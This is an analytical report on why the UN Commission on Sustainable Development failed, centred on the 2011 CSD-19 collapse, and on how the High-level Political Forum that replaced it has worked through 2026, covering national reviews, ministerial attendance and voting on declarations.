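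The fourth cycle began well. Delegates were satisfied with their discussions at the 2010 review session, especially on mining, transport and consumption, for which no other international body coordinated policy, though many participants privately questioned whether a long review year was useful. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–14 May 2011* (2011), most delegates considered the draft from the preparatory meeting a good basis for negotiation.

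László Borbély, Romania's environment minister, chaired CSD-19, which opened on 2 May 2011. It had five themes, and the most important was a ten-year framework of programmes on sustainable consumption and production, which governments had first called for in Johannesburg. The framework was meant to help countries meet their needs with fewer resources and less pollution. Borbély divided the draft between two working groups. The first took transport, chemicals, mining and the cross-cutting issues, including finance, and the second took the consumption framework, waste and the preamble.

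By the afternoon of Friday 13 May, the last scheduled day, three of the five themes were free of disagreement:

- On transport, delegates had agreed to promote public transport, railways and cleaner fuels. The EU had wanted compulsory fuel-economy labels, which the Group of 77 and the United States opposed, but delegates found wording on fuel economy that all of them could accept.
- On mining, they had agreed on the need for national laws to limit environmental damage, respect for the land rights of local and indigenous communities, and help for developing countries. The text also recognised each country's sovereign right to develop its minerals.
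- On consumption and production, they had agreed on a framework for 2011 to 2021, with a small board, UNEP as its secretariat and a trust fund for voluntary contributions. The United States had at first opposed a dedicated secretariat, and Canada, Norway and Japan had opposed the fund.

Delegates nearly agreed on waste, where the remaining disputes were mostly about money. They made much less progress on chemicals. The Group of 77 wanted to keep the passages on finance in the chemicals text, while the United States, the EU, Japan and Switzerland wanted them in a general section. Negotiators tried to settle the whole chemicals text in one all-or-nothing decision, and agreed to return to Friday morning's version if this failed. They never took the decision, because the United States and the Group of 77 could not agree on where to put the finance passages. The chemicals text went back to the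 session's officers full of square brackets, which mark wording that delegates have not agreed on.

The argument about placement was also about whether developed countries would promise anything new. The Group of 77 wanted "new and additional" funding for developing countries. The United States had said on the first day that budget cuts prevented it from making new commitments. During the talks, the Group of 77 agreed to drop finance clauses from the separate sections in return for promises to deal with them in the general section on means of implementation.

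The second dispute was over the rights of peoples living under colonial and foreign occupation, a subject unrelated to the five themes. The Group of 77 wanted the text to support these rights, and the United States, Canada, the EU and Japan opposed this. Arab delegates mainly had the Palestinians in mind, and some participants linked their firmness to rising tension in the Middle East. The Group of 77 also objected to the term "green economy", which it considered undefined.

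Borbély opened the closing plenary on Friday afternoon, dealt with routine business in six minutes and suspended the meeting so the talks could continue. When they failed, he wrote a package text on his own authority. It appeared online at 12:30 a.m. on Saturday, and he presented it to the plenary at 2:52 a.m., according to IISD Reporting Services' *Nineteenth Session of the UN Commission on Sustainable Development (CSD-19)* (2011).

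The package replaced "green economy" with "transition to a cleaner and more resource-efficient economy", which the Group of 77 found just as vague. It also left out several of the finance promises that the Group had received in exchange for giving up its earlier clauses. Accounts differ on whether the package mentioned people under occupation. Sudan, speaking for the Arab Group, expressed outrage that it did not mention their plight, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's analysis describes a passage on their rights that was weaker than the 2009 wording. The United Nations' *Sustainable Development Commission Concludes Session without Agreement on 10-Year Framework* (2011) also describes a dispute over how the text dealt with the issue, so a weak reference seems more likely than none.

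Argentina, speaking for the Group of 77, listed the changes the Group wanted. The EU refused to reopen the text. The United States said it could support the package "as is", and Japan and Canada also backed it. The Group of 77 said it had not expected to be told to "take it or leave it", although it had accepted a text on those terms in 2007. Pakistan and Nigeria offered to keep negotiating. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's detailed account of the night records no request for a vote on either the package or the texts delegates had already settled.

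At 7:19 Borbély proposed finishing the work at a later resumed session. The Group of 77 asked when it would take place, who would pay for delegates from developing countries to attend, and which text they would work from. The secretariat could not give a date or guarantee the money. Borbély suggested working from the text as it had stood at 5 pm on Friday, before his package. Saudi Arabia and Venezuela then insisted that every part of that text would be open to negotiation again, since delegations had made their concessions with the whole package in mind. The EU could not accept this, because it would have reopened the finished texts on transport, mining and consumption.

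While the EU consulted, delegates went home. When the meeting resumed at 8:31, Saudi Arabia asked for a count of the members present. The secretariat counted 24, but the commission needed 27 of its 53 members for a quorum. Borbély closed the meeting at 8:52.

*Still Awaiting a Roadmap for Sustainable Development* (Crowe, 2011) reported that Franz Perrez, Switzerland's ambassador for the environment, suspected the stated objections "may not have been the real reason" for the Group of 77's opposition. He said the Group had been unwilling to keep negotiating even after it had won concessions. The Group's many questions about a resumed session and the Saudi call for a count fit his suspicion. But members of the Group had offered to carry on that night, while the EU and the United States refused to change the package, and both sides preferred no agreement to the one on offer. The Group also had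 a specific grievance, since it had given up clauses on finance without receiving everything it was promised in return.

### What happened to the agreed texts

The commission adopted none of the three finished texts. Borbély left the whole document as it was, including the brackets, hoping it would help other negotiators later. Perrez told Crowe that some members began to discuss whether UNEP and a coalition of willing countries could start the consumption framework without the commission.

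In June 2012, at the Rio+20 conference, governments adopted the framework that the working group had completed in 2011. The failure at CSD-19 therefore delayed it by about a year.

No UN body formally adopted the mining text, which would have been one of the first significant global agreements on the subject. At Rio+20, governments included only general paragraphs on mining and transport in their final declaration. The consumption framework probably survived because it had strong supporters outside the commission. The EU considered it the most important result CSD-19 could produce, the UN Secretary-General had publicly called for it, and UNEP was ready to run it. Mining had no comparable supporter and no UN body to take it up. The ministers responsible for mining did not attend the CSD-19 roundtable on it, and the room was almost empty.

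## Which design features did the damage: the assessments of 2011 to 2013

After CSD-19, delegates, UN officials and NGOs offered at least seven explanations for the commission's failure. Its mandate was too broad, nobody checked whether countries carried out its decisions, and most of the ministers who came were responsible for the environment. It worked by consensus, reported through ECOSOC, followed an agenda fixed years ahead and had no money. All seven are broadly accurate, but most were equally accurate in the 1990s, when the commission agreed on texts every year, so they cannot all explain why it later stopped.

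### Who assessed the commission, and how

The closest thing to an official inquiry into the commission's failure is the UN Secretary-General's 20-page report *Lessons learned from the Commission on Sustainable Development* (A/67/757). The General Assembly had asked for the report, which came out on 26 February 2013, while governments were negotiating over the commission's successor. It drew on written submissions from 14 states, the EU, UN agencies and major groups.

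Fourteen states are about 7 per cent of the UN's membership, although the EU wrote on behalf of 27 governments. Some respondents also had a stake in the answer, since delegations had accused UN agencies of ignoring the commission's decisions, and governments had positions to defend on what should come next. The report is good evidence of what members had grown tired of, but it records opinions and does not measure effects, so a fault that everyone mentions may only be the easiest one to see.

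*IFSD* (2011) is an earlier, shorter assessment that the UNCSD Secretariat wrote in October 2011 while preparing the Rio+20 conference. It does not claim to be a systematic analysis, and it calls its table of the commission's better and worse results a "strawman". The table lists country reporting, monitoring of financial contributions, follow-up, energy and relations with UN agencies as weaker, and forests, oceans, indicators and openness to major groups as stronger. The paper describes tracing the commission's effect on the environment as practically impossible, because the commission's decisions were not binding.

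At the commission's final session, in September 2013, governments discussed lessons learned. According to IISD, the think tank that publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, participants agreed that involving outside groups had been one of the commission's main strengths. They wanted its successor to be more flexible and to connect environmental, social and economic policy better.

### Weaknesses that were there from the start

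All nine sessions from 1993 to 2001 produced agreed texts, while two of the four policy sessions from 2005 to 2011 did not. The numbers are small, but if the two failures had been distributed at random among the thirteen sessions, both would have been in the last four about one time in thirteen. A real decline is more likely than bad luck, but whatever caused it must have changed or begun to matter more at some point.

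The commission's mandate stayed broad. Covering dozens of subjects made it hard to set priorities or examine any subject in depth, but the breadth also allowed the commission to take up subjects that no other UN body covered, such as forests in 1995 and mining in 2010. With a narrower mandate, the commission might have been better organised but might also have had less reason to exist.

The commission's practice of deciding by consensus also stayed the same throughout, although its rules always allowed a vote. Consensus allowed the EU to block a text in 2007 and the Group of 77 to block one in 2011. But governments with opposed interests in oil and nuclear power had reached consensus on energy in 2001. Because the practice made failure possible every year, something else must explain why the commission failed to agree in 2007 and 2011.

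Many critics blamed the commission's place in the UN hierarchy. IISD's *Overseeing Agenda 2030*, a commentary written after the forum had replaced the commission, argues that putting the commission under ECOSOC "virtually guaranteed its lack of effectiveness". According to the UNCSD Secretariat, ECOSOC generally did not discuss its commissions' recommendations in detail, and the commissions had little contact with one another. It added that the main environmental treaties reported to the General Assembly rather than to ECOSOC.

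The clearest example is the 2009 agreement on agriculture. The food crisis of 2008 and 2009 had made the subject urgent, and the UNCSD Secretariat considered the agreement's recommendations strong. Yet no UN agency's governing body took them up, and in practice they led only to a few technical training projects.

A higher rank might not have helped much. The forest and ocean proposals of the 1990s passed through ECOSOC and the General Assembly intact. Governments also make up the agencies' governing bodies, so any state that had adopted the agriculture recommendations in New York could have raised them at the Food and Agriculture Organization in Rome. None did so successfully, which suggests that governments were poorly coordinated internally. A more senior body in New York would not necessarily have fixed that.

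The lack of money caused bitterness throughout, but the timing counts against it as the main cause of the decline. Official aid stayed below its Rio level until 2002, so the commission reached all its early agreements before aid recovered. The squeeze of 2011 differed in that the United States had ruled out new commitments from the start, which left little to trade with.

Weak follow-up was as old as the other problems, but it probably became more harmful. A long-time observer told the Earth Negotiations Bulletin in 2011 that most of the commission's decisions "resemble a do-it-yourself guide". Governments read them and filed them away, and the commission did not check what happened next. This also affected the negotiations. If nobody will check whether a promise is kept, diplomats defend its wording mainly because they will copy it into the next document. The Bulletin blamed this habit for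 the disputes at CSD-19 over "new" funding and foreign occupation.

In the 1990s the commission could often manage without follow-up because its best results were proposals that other bodies took over, such as a forest panel, an ocean process and a chemicals treaty. After Johannesburg, governments made its main job seeing that countries carried out existing commitments. This was the work it did worst, and they gave it no better tools for it.

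### Attendance

The complaint about ministers is the easiest to test, because the UNCSD Secretariat counted those who spoke at seven sessions. Its figures include deputy ministers:

| Session | Ministers speaking | Share responsible for the environment | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSD-1, 1993 | 35 | 77% | Yes |
| CSD-5, 1997 | 42 | 90% | Yes |
| CSD-9, 2001 | 37 | 75% | Yes |
| CSD-13, 2005 | 89 | 49% | Yes |
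| CSD-15, 2007 | 107 | 54% | No |
| CSD-17, 2009 | 54 | 83% | Yes |
| CSD-19, 2011 | 16 | 63% | No |

Attendance by senior officials from varied fields evidently did not guarantee a deal. The session with the most ministers failed, though about half of them came from outside the environment field. Two years later the commission reached agreement with half as many ministers, most of them from environment ministries.

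The count is rough because more than 40 ministers were listed as attending CSD-19 but only 16 spoke, and many countries let a bloc such as the Group of 77 or the EU speak for them. It also covers only those who came to New York. Who took part may have mattered more afterwards, when someone had to find money or change a law, and finance ministers were still almost entirely absent.

Kaasa suggested that attendance could also matter because developing countries usually sent weaker delegations, which some observers thought fell back on general political positions instead of discussing details. That fits the argument over foreign occupation at CSD-19 fairly well. But poor attendance was also at least partly an effect of the CSD's weakness, since busy ministers had little reason to attend a meeting whose decisions nobody followed up.

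### Dodds's diagnosis and the reporting puzzle

Dodds was more specific than the official assessments. He traced the decline to the programme of 2003, which he thought ran for too long, relied on a two-year cycle that did not work and left no room for new issues. In an article for the commission's last day, he also blamed what he called the "removal of mandatory reporting by national ministries", and argued that governments then stopped taking part or sent junior officials.

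This conflicts with every other account. Chasek and the UN's own documents described reporting as voluntary from the beginning. The UNCSD Secretariat also refers to voluntary national reporting, so there was no reporting duty for governments to remove in 2003.

A rougher version of the article on his own website may explain what he meant. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Dodds (2013) wrote that *development* ministries no longer had to report on "IDA or sustainable development". "IDA" is probably a slip for ODA, official development assistance. The commission's mandate included regular reviews of donors' progress towards the UN aid target, so he may have meant the pressure on donors in the 1990s, which could have weakened without any change in the rules.

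His account of the effects does not fit the numbers well either. IISD cites a UN count of 405 national reports on the commission's themes between 2004 and 2011, or about 51 a year. The UN's figures for 1999 to 2001 range from 43 to 53 a year. The two counts may differ in how they include several reports from one country, but they show no collapse. The number of ministers speaking also rose sharply after 2003 and fell only after the failure of 2007.

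Dodds's objection to long programmes also fits the dates poorly. He argued that no programme should last more than five years, because longer ones lose momentum. But the first failure came in May 2007, four years after the commission adopted its programme.

His criticism of the locked agenda is stronger, though it mainly explains what happened after a session failed. Both failed sessions dealt with timely subjects. Energy and climate change were near the top of the international agenda in 2007, and the UN Secretary-General personally pressed for the consumption framework in 2011. But when the energy talks collapsed, the programme moved on to agriculture, and the agreement to return to energy was lost with the rest of the text. Because the agenda was fixed in advance, the commission covered agriculture during the food crisis only by coincidence, and it had no dedicated place for the financial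 crisis of the same period.

Dodds blamed political events as well as design. He thought sustainable development lost importance after the election of President Bush and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both came shortly before the new programme, so its effects are hard to separate from those of a worse political climate.

### Energy in 2001 and 2007

Comparing sessions on the same subject removes some of these difficulties. The commission dealt with energy in both 2001 and 2007, by consensus and under the same mandate. It succeeded in 2001 and failed in 2007.

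One difference was preparation. The group of government experts that worked on the 2001 decision dealt only with energy, and met for a week in March 2000 and another in February and March 2001. According to IISD's *Summary report, 26 February* (2001), its subjects included rural supply, efficiency, renewables, fossil fuels and nuclear technology. However, Kvetny, who attended the first meeting as an NGO observer, called it a "brainstorm with no focus" in *Expert Group Has to Improve*. The meeting had 33 national representatives, mainly from the North.

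The experts had nevertheless agreed on many paragraphs by the end of the second meeting. IISD reported from CSD-9 that they left open the passages on nuclear power, international cooperation and the role of markets, so ministers and diplomats knew in advance which issues were unresolved. In 2007 delegates had one preparatory week for energy, industry, air pollution and climate change together.

Another difference was that delegates adopted five separate decisions at CSD-9 but negotiated a single document at CSD-15. When that document failed in 2007, governments also lost provisions on which they broadly agreed, including those on cleaner cooking fuels, information on air pollution and money for protecting the ozone layer.

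These differences favour the older method, but the politics had changed too. Oil prices had almost tripled, and the EU wanted to influence the climate negotiations due in Bali that December. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the EU hoped an early climate deal would bring certainty to its carbon market. Germany held the presidencies of both the EU and the G8 group of large economies, and used them to press for more. Some delegates feared that the EU's proposed review of energy policy would lead to a system of accountability outside the UN.

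Most importantly, the EU refused in 2007 to leave out the hardest points, as governments had done to reach agreement in 2001. More preparation could have reduced the number of disputes but could not have made the EU accept a weak text. According to the Bulletin, the session's officers should have controlled the drafting better and offered compromises earlier, but even a strong chair could not have overcome divisions this deep.

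### Agriculture in 2009 and the failure of 2011

The sessions of 2009 (CSD-17) and 2011 (CSD-19) were more alike. Delegates prepared for CSD-17 at a one-week meeting in February, according to IISD's *Summary report, 4–15 May 2009* (2009), and had a similar meeting before CSD-19. Both sessions ended with a package text from the chair. IISD reported that delegates adopted the 2009 text by acclamation.

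The number of subjects does not explain the difference. CSD-17 had six themes (United Nations, 2009), one more than CSD-19, but they overlapped heavily: agriculture, rural development, land, drought, desertification and Africa. A government could send one team that understood most of them. CSD-19's themes of transport, chemicals, waste, mining and consumption usually belong to different ministries and industries.

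The chairs also wrote different compromises, and a different package might have passed in 2011. The 2009 text stated that foreign occupation "must be combated and eliminated", which developed countries disliked but accepted. The 2011 text mentioned only removing obstacles to the rights of people living under occupation, and it left out finance promises that the Group of 77 had already made concessions to get.

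The cause is uncertain because outside events also differed between 2009 and 2011. The food crisis gave governments a reason to agree on farming in 2009. In 2011, tension in the Middle East and tight donor budgets made agreement harder. A more generous passage on occupation could also have led the United States to reject the text.

### Decisions on water, with and without a review

When the commission adopted its decisions on water and sanitation in 2005, it scheduled separate sessions for 2008 and 2012 to check what had happened to them. It made no comparable arrangement for the 2009 recommendations on agriculture, which the UN agencies ignored. The UNCSD Secretariat thought that regular follow-up had "proved beneficial" because it was a way to monitor whether countries were carrying out the policies.

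This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the Secretariat gave no figures and the commission never held the 2012 review. Governments would probably have paid attention to water even without the commission. The Millennium Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2015, included a measurable target for safe drinking water and sanitation, and the World Health Organization and UNICEF already tracked progress towards it. Still, because a review was scheduled, somebody at least had to look at the decision again.

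### Why one package was so risky

Delegates at CSD-19 lost their finished texts on transport, mining and consumption because the same document also contained unresolved disputes. Combining subjects in one document creates more opportunities to veto all of them.

Suppose a commission is considering texts on five subjects, and each text independently has a 90 per cent chance of escaping a fatal objection. If governments adopt the texts separately, an average of 4.5 will pass. If they adopt them only as a package, all five must escape a fatal objection, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. In the other 41 per cent of cases, governments adopt none of the texts.

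The CSD-19 document also had a preamble and a general section on finance and other cross-cutting issues, and the dispute over occupation affected both. These bring the total to seven parts, which lowers the chance to 48 per cent.

The risks were not independent, because the same dispute about money affected most of the document. In the extreme case where a single dispute threatens every part equally, the package is no riskier than any one part, and its chance of agreement would be 90 per cent. The figure of 59 per cent therefore illustrates the danger and is not an estimate for CSD-19.

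Packages also have the advantage of allowing trades. Suppose developed countries badly want a programme on consumption that would slightly disadvantage developing countries, and developing countries badly want a fund that would cost developed countries a little. Under consensus, either proposal would fail on its own because one side would lose by it, but the two could pass together because both sides would gain more than they gave up. Governments that refuse all packages will miss agreements of this kind.

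Negotiators at CSD-19 traded finance clauses in one part of the text for finance clauses in another, so Saudi Arabia and Venezuela could argue that no part was finished until the whole document was. If the commission had adopted the mining text alone, developed countries might have kept a concession without giving one in return.

But much of this problem came from how the bargain was structured. Moving the finance clauses to one place avoided duplication, as the United States and several others wanted, but it also made agreement on transport, chemicals and mining depend on resolving a single dispute about money. If each text had contained its own finance clause, governments could have settled and adopted the texts separately.

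The occupation clause is harder to defend as part of a trade, because nobody was exchanging it for progress on waste or transport. With separate texts, the Arab states could still have raised it and blocked one text after another, but they would have had to do so openly each time, on subjects on which their own bloc had agreed.

CSD-9 is a better model. Its negotiators traded concessions across subjects but wrote the results as separate decisions, so they did not have to make every sentence depend on every other.

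### Would any design have failed?

A rival explanation is that rich and poor states wanted different things, and no set of rules could have changed this. The UNCSD Secretariat urged critics to consider whether their complaints were about the commission or about a "broader lack of political agreement" visible across the UN. Its main example was the dispute over money, technology and training. The Secretariat had a motive for saying so, since it belonged to the UN department that had served the commission. But its point is serious, because governments had the same dispute when they negotiated the commission's founding.

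Governments had conflicting interests, but a North-South divide describes the conflict better in 2011 than in 2007. At CSD-19 in 2011, the Group of 77 opposed the main developed countries. At CSD-15 in 2007, the United States, Canada and the Group of 77 ended up on the same side, against the EU and Switzerland, and the Group was itself divided over energy.

The strongest evidence against the claim that any design would have failed is that governments adopted the consumption framework at Rio+20, thirteen months after CSD-19. Their basic interests had not changed much, but the framework no longer depended on the chair's package from CSD-19. Rio+20 had other advantages, including the attendance of national leaders and a host government determined to avoid a failure, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the design. Still, it shows that the conflict between rich and poor countries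 did not rule out agreement on this subject.

Conflicting interests explain the commission's weakness better than they explain its collapses. Governments deliberately denied it money and a duty to report, so a cleverer designer could not simply have added them.

### Which causes mattered most

Any ranking of the design features by the damage they did is a matter of judgement. Even Kaasa, who studied the Commission's first decade in detail, could not separate the effects of design, power and leadership. For the second decade, it helps to distinguish the failure to adopt texts from the failure of adopted texts to change anything.

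The package did the most direct damage to negotiations because, together with consensus, it allowed disputes over a few paragraphs to destroy finished work on other subjects. The evidence is strongest for 2011. In 2007 the commission lost some useful provisions because of the package, but energy would probably have remained unsettled without it.

Weak follow-up did the most damage to the commission's influence. It explains why the 2009 agreement had so little effect, and it gave ministers, businesses and UN agencies less reason to take part. Poor preparation probably did the next most damage, since the commission had once narrowed disputes by preparing better and then largely stopped doing so. The rigid agenda did harm mainly because it kept the commission from recovering after a failure.

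These problems partly explain why only environment officials attended, which in turn made the problems worse. The commission's position under ECOSOC and its lack of money limited what it could achieve from the start, but they do not explain why it did worse after 2003. The broad mandate seems the least convincing cause, because much of the commission's useful work depended on it.

Governments would have had to give up something important to provide money or accept monitoring. Adopting finished texts separately would not have required new powers, rule changes or extra funds.

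## The replacement forum, 2012 to 2026: what was changed and what it achieved

At the Rio+20 conference in June 2012, thirteen months after CSD-19 collapsed, governments agreed to replace the commission. Its replacement, the High-level Political Forum on Sustainable Development, first met on 24 September 2013, straight after the commission's last session. The forum's designers knew the complaints about the commission because the Secretary-General's report on its failings came out while they were negotiating, and they acted on some of those complaints.

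### What governments decided in 2012 and 2013

In paragraph 84 of *The Future We Want*, the outcome document of Rio+20, governments agreed to set up a "universal" forum that would build on the commission's strengths and then replace it. Paragraph 85 listed what the forum "could" do, such as provide political leadership, review progress and bring science closer to policy. Paragraph 86 left the format to the General Assembly, which settled it in July 2013 in resolution 67/290.

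The new forum meets under both ECOSOC and the General Assembly, as the Secretary-General explained a month later in the United Nations' *Implementation of Agenda 21* (2013). It meets under ECOSOC for eight days every year, with three days reserved for ministers. Every four years, heads of state and government also meet for two days under the General Assembly. All UN members can take part fully, and each meeting ends with a negotiated declaration.

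The resolution also provided for regular reviews of what countries were doing, starting in 2016. These became the voluntary national reviews, in which a government reports on its own progress, when and how it chooses, and presents the report in New York. In 2015 governments adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals with 169 targets, most of them due by 2030. This gave the reviews an agreed baseline for measuring progress, which the commission had never had.

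Governments asked for a Global Sustainable Development Report to give them scientific advice. The UN secretariat produced a pilot version in 2013 that mapped existing assessments and pointed out emerging issues. Governments later gave the job to a group of 15 independent scientists appointed by the Secretary-General, who published full reports in 2019 and 2023.

| Weakness of the commission | What governments changed |
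|---|---|
| Only 53 members | All UN members take part fully |
| Low rank, below ECOSOC | Leaders meet under the General Assembly every four years, but yearly sessions stay under ECOSOC |
| Mostly environment ministers | Ministers meet during ECOSOC's own session, with economic and social policy on the agenda |
| National reports that the commission rarely discussed | Governments present voluntary national reviews in person |
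| Themes fixed up to 14 years ahead | The forum can take up new challenges, and its theme follows ECOSOC's |
| Weak link to science | Global Sustainable Development Report |
| One text adopted by consensus | No real change |
| No money of its own | No change |

The forum also has less time each year than the commission had. The same UN department that had served the commission became its secretariat.

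### Who has reported

Countries presented 437 reviews to the forum between 2016 and July 2026, according to *SDGs* (2026), an analysis by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations. Only Haiti, Myanmar and the United States have never presented one. China, India, Germany and Saudi Arabia, which had not reported to the commission a month before its 2001 energy session, have all presented reviews.

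Governments do not report to the forum more often than they did to the commission. The forum received 437 reviews over eleven sessions, or about 40 a year, from a fifth of the UN's members. The commission had received a similar number each year, and most countries had reported to it at least once by 2002. The forum reached nearly every country because governments took turns for a decade and very few refused.

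The content of national reporting has changed more than its frequency. A voluntary national review covers a country's progress on the goals under that country's name, rather than being merged into a general summary, and a senior official has to present it and answer questions.

Governments have also returned to present further reviews. *Summary of the 2026 Session of the High-level Political Forum* (Jungcurt, 2026) lists the 36 countries that presented that July, all of which had presented before. Twelve gave their second review, twenty their third, three their fourth and Uruguay its fifth. (CIVICUS counts Togo's as a fifth too.) But the number of presenters has fallen from 47 in 2019 to 35 in 2025 and 36 in 2026. At that rate, each country presents about once every five years, which is a long time to go without being asked whether it kept its previous commitments.

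### What happens in a review

The chair of the 2026 session asked each country to keep its presentation to ten minutes. Questioners had two minutes each, and presenters then had five minutes to reply. In the United Nations (2026) transcript of the last afternoon, Egypt and Rwanda presented together and nine speakers responded. Each country received about 25 minutes in total, if the question time is split evenly between them.

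Six of the nine speakers represented governments. All six congratulated the presenters, and most asked for advice or more detail. Jamaica's speaker, for example, asked what Rwanda had learned from moving households out of high-risk areas.

The two non-governmental groups asked the harder questions. One asked Egypt how it would help the most vulnerable when debt payments were using up so much revenue, and said the water available per person had fallen. The Women's Major Group asked Rwanda how it would protect the independence of NGOs under a 2024 law that gave the authorities wide discretion over them, and when it would adopt a living wage policy. Rwanda's finance minister replied that civil society was a strong partner whose work was welcome. He did not mention the law or the living wage, and the chair closed the discussion.

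This is still more scrutiny than the commission usually provided. Outside groups can question a finance minister in public, and the exchange goes on record. But they can't ask a follow-up question, and nobody has to find out whether the answer was true.

Nobody checks the written reports either. CIVICUS points out that a government need not consult civil society or confirm its claims with independent data. It rates civic space in 17 of the 36 countries that presented in 2026 as "repressed" or "closed", its two worst categories. When asked about the protection of human rights defenders, Guinea-Bissau said that all groups in the country enjoyed freedom of speech. CIVICUS produces these ratings itself and campaigns for a larger role for its members, but it is right about the rules. Governments specified in 2015 that the reviews should be voluntary and led by states. When the Secretary-General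 proposed common guidelines in 2016, he let each country decide the scope and format of its review, IISD reported.

Some governments have chosen to examine their own progress more strictly. Norway used peer review and a citizens' panel in 2026. Moldova reported that its progress on health and on cities had reversed, Switzerland said it was moving too slowly to meet its national 2030 targets, and Kiribati acknowledged stagnating poverty rates and a rising suicide rate. A careful reader can learn a good deal from such reports, but a flattering report counts for just as much, and readers need other sources to tell them apart.

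### Which ministers come

Most of the ministers who spoke at the commission were responsible for the environment. Of the 36 people who led the presentations in Jungcurt's account of the 2026 forum, 22 were ministers or prime ministers. Eleven of those 22 held finance, economy or planning posts, and only three were responsible for the environment. The other 14 presenters were ambassadors or officials.

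The comparison is imperfect because one set of figures covers everyone who spoke and the other covers only those presenting their own country's review, but the difference is too large to come from the counting method alone. The goals cover jobs, schools, health and industry as well as the environment, so a government that has to report on all of them has reason to send the ministry that coordinates its plans.

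All eleven finance, economy and planning ministers came from Africa or the Middle East. Most donor countries did not send finance ministers. Norway sent its minister for international development, Italy an under-secretary for the environment and Switzerland a state secretary. One likely reason for the difference is that poorer countries use the reviews to ask for finance. Liberia's minister talked about falling aid, and Rwanda's said that speeding up progress would require spending between 11.7 and 20.7 per cent of GDP, up from 7.6 per cent now.

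Overall attendance has remained high. The United Nations' *Concluding High-level Political Forum, Member States Adopt Ministerial Declaration* (2025) reports 6,000 participants that year, including more than 100 ministers, far more than attended CSD-19.

### How the forum adopts its declarations

Under Resolution 67/290, the forum must make every effort to reach consensus. Its declaration is still a single document covering many subjects, with 65 paragraphs in the 2026 version. In principle, one dispute could block the whole document as easily as disputes over finance and foreign occupation blocked the CSD-19 text. This has not happened in recent years, because delegations have requested votes on the paragraphs they could not agree on.

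These are the recorded votes of the last three sessions, with the figures for 2024 taken from Global Issues' *UN forum on sustainable development concludes with renewed commitment* (2024) and from a report republished by the fisheries group ICSF:

| Year | Question put to the vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Add a paragraph urging states not to use unilateral economic measures that violate international law | 105 | 11 | 46 |
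| 2024 | Keep a paragraph on peoples under foreign occupation | 122 | 2 | 39 |
| 2025 | Amend paragraph 48 | 52 | 99 | 2 |
| 2025 | Keep paragraph 14 | 116 | 2 | 36 |
| 2025 | Keep paragraphs 39, 56, 58, 61 and 62 | 141 | 2 | 5 |
| 2025 | Keep paragraph 72 | 145 | 1 | 1 |
| 2025 | Adopt the whole declaration | 154 | 2 | 2 |
| 2026 | Delete a reference to the 2023 climate agreement | 82 | 54 | 12 |
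| 2026 | Keep paragraph 18 | 113 | 1 | 34 |

According to Jungcurt, the 2025 disputes were about self-determination under occupation, the effects of conflict, sexual and reproductive rights, and gender. In 2024 and 2026, the forum adopted the declaration as a whole without a vote after settling the disputed paragraphs.

The 2026 session shows the procedure most clearly. The ambassadors of Albania and Sierra Leone led three months of talks, with six full readings of the draft. They used the "silence procedure", under which a text is accepted unless a delegation objects before a deadline. The Group of 77 objected to a mention of the UAE Consensus, in which governments at the 2023 Dubai climate conference called for a transition away from fossil fuels. Uruguay, speaking for the Group, argued that the energy section should not refer to specific initiatives under the climate treaty. Ireland, speaking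 for the EU, replied that 198 parties had adopted the agreement by consensus less than three years earlier.

The forum deleted the reference. Brazil, Colombia and the United Arab Emirates, all members of the Group of 77, then defended the agreement. The Group has more than 130 members, but its amendment received only 82 votes, so dozens of members did not vote for it.

Israel then asked for a vote on paragraph 18, which it said contained "politicized elements", and lost the vote. CIVICUS says the paragraph concerned the self-determination of peoples under colonial and foreign occupation, while Jungcurt describes it as a general passage on peace and conflict. CIVICUS is probably right, since the result closely resembles the 2024 vote on occupation. The chair then asked whether anyone objected to the declaration as a whole, and nobody did.

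Delegates thus dealt in one vote with what was probably the same subject that had helped cause CSD-19 to fail. They needed no new rules, and during the voting the chair cited the rules of procedure of ECOSOC's functional commissions, which delegates at CSD-19 could also have used.

### What the votes cost

Voting has allowed the forum to keep adopting declarations, but it also allows a majority to weaken them. The reference deleted in 2026 was to wording that every party to the climate treaty had accepted. Under strict consensus, the EU could have refused to adopt an energy section without that reference, as it refused a weak energy text in 2007. Instead, it expressed regret and supported the declaration. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the declaration is worth. The text was weak by 2007 standards, but governments kept the paragraphs on water, cities and infrastructure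 despite the dispute over energy.

A majority can also adopt wording that later meetings repeat. In 2024, 57 states opposed or abstained on the paragraph on unilateral economic measures. The paragraph reappeared a year later in the United Nations' *Ministerial declaration of the high-level segment of the 2025 session* (2025), where governments "reiterate" it, and the UN's account of that session mentions no separate vote on it. In July 2026, a General Assembly declaration on cities included almost the same sentence. Diplomats therefore have the same reason to fight over wording as they had at the commission.

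Voting has not made the talks more pleasant either. Australia, speaking also for Canada and New Zealand, complained in 2026 that they were too long and marked by "disruptive and poor faith practices". The UK objected that a paragraph on climate had appeared after several rounds of the silence procedure. The EU dissociated itself from new caveats on the participation of outside groups, and Russia from a paragraph on peace and security. Paraguay and Iran stressed that following up on the goals was voluntary.

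A more basic problem is that the declaration has little to do with the session it concludes. Delegates had finished most of the text before the first country presented its review, and Egypt and Rwanda presented theirs immediately before the vote. The declaration contains general advice on preparing reviews, but delegates could not have used what the 36 countries said that week when they drafted it. Drafting early avoids another night like the one at CSD-19, but it means that ministers meet to approve what ambassadors have already settled.

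The declarations also remain recommendations. A majority can adopt one over a large donor's objections, but it cannot make that donor pay for anything.

### The United States and the forum

The United States has gone further than any other country in opposing the forum's texts. In 2024 it voted with Israel against the paragraph on occupation but let the declaration pass without a vote. In March 2025 it told the General Assembly that it rejected the Sustainable Development Goals. That July it voted with Israel again, this time against the declaration as a whole. It also voted against every paragraph that the forum voted to keep, and on one of them it was the only country to vote no.

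In January 2026 President Trump ordered the US to withdraw from 66 international organisations and UN bodies. His memorandum (Federal Register, 2026) lists the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, the forum's secretariat. A state cannot resign from a UN department, so withdrawal here means that the US stops taking part in the body's work or paying for it, as far as the law allows (IBFD, *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities*, 2026). The Secretary-General responded that contributions to the UN's regular budget are a legal obligation, according to IISD's *US Withdraws from 65 International Organizations, UN Agencies*.

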